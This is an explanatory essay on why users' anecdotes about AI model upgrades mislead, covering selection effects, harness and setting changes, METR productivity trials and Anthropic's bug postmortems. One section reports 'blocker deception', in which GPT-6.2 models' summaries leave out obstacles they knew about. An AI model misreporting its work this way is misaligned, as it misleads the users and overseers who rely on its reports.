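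The people who post are also an unrepresentative sample, because vendors choose which launch testimonials to print and forum users choose whether to post. Suppose 10,000 users compare two equally good versions, and 2,500 see a breakthrough, 2,500 see a decline and 5,000 see no difference. If 4% of the first group, 2% of the second and 0.2% of the third post about it, the forum will have 100 posts about breakthroughs, 50 about declines and 10 about no change. Posts about breakthroughs will outnumber posts about declines two to one, even though the versions are equally good. A week of bad publicity could easily reverse the posting rates, and most posts would then report a decline.

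When METR (2026) published a survey on AI use in May, it noted that observations from wide deployment, such as user anecdotes, are cheap and plentiful and cover a great range of tasks, but typically suffer from selection effects. Surveying everyone in a fixed group would reduce these effects, but METR's most serious worry about surveys is that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. Its survey has separate questions about how much faster people work with AI and how much more value they produce.

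### What else changes on the day of an upgrade

Users rarely give the old and new versions exactly the same task. After the old version fails, the user knows more about the problem and may write a better request, mention the right file or rule out the mistake the old version made. The new version then gets an easier task. Trying the old version again with the improved request would correct for this, but someone whose bug is already fixed has little reason to do it.

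Users may also shift towards work that AI does well, as some developers in METR's more recent productivity study said they had. This shift raises their success rate even if the model has not improved.

The harness often changes at the same time as the model. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, it also added an instruction to Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests and found one on which the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Until Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, users' impressions of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code partly reflected its effects.

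The two versions also had different default settings. Since April 7, Claude Code had used high reasoning effort for Opus 4.6, but it used the higher "xhigh" level for Opus 4.7. A user who switched models without changing the settings therefore also raised the reasoning effort. The effort setting probably helped Opus 4.7 and the new instruction hurt it, and nobody could determine the net effect just by using the model.

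### Reports that leave out the obstacles

Many users judge an agent's work by its final summary, so a new version can seem to finish more jobs just by admitting fewer failures. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a finding of this kind that OpenAI made in November 2026. Both GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but in two tests their reports more often left out something they knew had blocked them, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so a user's experience may depend on the harness.

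This could distort a comparison, as an invented example shows. Two versions each finish 70 of 100 jobs. The old version's summaries mention the obstacle in 24 of its 30 failures, and the new version's in only 15. A user who reads only the summaries will count 76 successes for the old version and 85 for the new one. The apparent gain of nine jobs comes entirely from failures the user didn't notice.

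### Feeling faster and being faster

People also tend to find what they expect. The best-known example in software work is METR's first productivity trial, although it compared working with AI to working without it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

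The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it made tasks take 19% longer. After the study, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes, and they believed it had taken about 80.

The developers misjudged how work with AI compared to work without it, but they weren't generally bad at judging time. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and the 19% result itself comes from times they reported for each task. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, and someone who upgrades to a new model doesn't usually see how the old one would have done the same work.

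Screen recordings suggest why the work might have felt faster. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues couldn't establish whether the developers had accepted slower work because it was easier. Outside experts were even further off than the developers, with economists predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

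The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. These developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI to contribute, and the projects were large and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. For anecdotes, the more important result is how badly the developers still misjudged AI's effect on their speed after many hours of use.

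METR (2026) published an update in February. It had begun a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. Negative numbers in the table mean that tasks took less time with AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
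| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR thinks the estimates probably understate AI's benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

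Measuring time also became harder because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it difficult to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, crediting newer models with "material acceleration". That conclusion is plausible, but it relies on developers' own accounts as well as on the experiment.

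Factors other than better models could explain the change from +19% to −18%. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they had gained experience. They also had more reason to hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, and agents such as Claude Code and Codex had come into wider use. Neither experiment assigned developers to an old or a new version of a model, so neither measures the effect of an upgrade.

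The trial also doesn't measure how badly people misjudge a model upgrade. They might judge upgrades more accurately than Becker's developers judged the effect of AI, because switching models changes how people work less than starting to use AI does. However, the difference between two neighbouring versions is usually smaller too, so a smaller error is enough to hide a real difference or make one seem to exist when it doesn't.

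A direct test of expectation would have people use the same version twice, once under the old name and once under the new one, in random order. Any consistent preference for the newer name would have to come from the label. A single team can run a similar blind test by having a colleague secretly choose the version for each job. If users can't identify the version better than chance, their confident comparisons of the two are weak evidence.

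### When users noticed faults that tests had missed

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation, but Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run its models.

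*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) dates two of the faults. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and worsened in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), adds that the second fault affected the older Claude Opus 3. Anthropic declared the incident resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first of these faults began.

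Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to the company's postmortem, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test that checks only the final result. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

The users' reports were also hard to interpret. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary, the complaints seemed to contradict one another because Anthropic runs Claude on three types of hardware and the symptoms differed between them. Some people suspected the company of deliberately weakening its models when demand was high. Anthropic denied this and, as quoted by Willison, attributed the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone".

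Something similar happened with Claude Code in 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes made the program appear to freeze. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had announced the change inside the program, so expectation may have influenced some of these complaints. But Anthropic's own tests had also found slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and the company restored the old setting on April 7.

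Expectation can't so easily explain the next set of user reports. On March 26 Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made it delete reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, though nobody had told them to look for these and Anthropic didn't yet know about the bug.

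The faulty code had passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. It also occurred only after a long pause, such as when a developer resumed a session after lunch, so an agent working through a benchmark without a break would not trigger it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

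The users' one advantage over the testers was their number. If a fault affects one session in 200, a tester who runs 200 sessions has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.995²⁰⁰). The same fault would affect about 5,000 of a million user sessions. Even if only a few dozen of those users complain, one of them may give an engineer the example needed to find the fault.

The same users were much less reliable about the cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms they reported varied widely with when they used the program and which features they relied on. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) concluded that the problems were real but that the models hadn't caused them. Someone who had cited the complaints as proof that Opus 4.6 had become worse at programming would have been wrong.

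These two cases also don't show how often such complaints are justified, because Anthropic publishes a postmortem when it finds a fault, while complaints that lead nowhere usually leave no comparable record. Some level of complaint is evidently routine, since in March 2026 the company had trouble distinguishing the first reports from normal variation in user feedback.

An anecdote can expose a fault more easily than it can establish a new ability. For example, one reproducible case can prove that a harness deletes the model's reasoning. A solved task can prove that the new version can solve it, but a claim of progress also requires that the old version can't solve it, or solves it much less often.

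### Details that make an anecdote worth following up

Here are two invented posts about Claude Fable 5.2. In the first, a user calls the model a huge leap because it fixed a bug in minutes after Fable 5.1 had failed for days. In the second, a user links to the code as it was before the fix and gives the exact prompt, harness version and effort setting. This user ran both models five times on the same afternoon and judged the results with a test prepared beforehand. Fable 5.1 failed every attempt, and Fable 5.2 passed four.

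The detailed post is far better evidence. If the two versions were equally good at this task, there would be a less than 1% chance that the old one would fail all five attempts and the new one would pass at least four, whatever their shared success rate. The prepared test also keeps the writer from mistaking a confident summary for a repair. If the writer lists other jobs on which the new version did no better, the post is less likely to describe only the most impressive result.

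The link to the code is probably the most useful detail, since it lets a stranger repeat the comparison. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults of 2026 because users sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Complaints are also more useful when they describe a precise symptom. An engineer can do little with "it feels dumber", but "it forgets why it made an edit when I return after lunch" suggests where to look.

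To follow up a claimed breakthrough, a reader should first rerun the old version under the same conditions as the new one, including the improved prompt. If the old version now solves the task, the apparent improvement probably came from luck, the prompt or the harness. If it repeatedly fails while the new version repeatedly succeeds, the task is worth adding to a structured private test.
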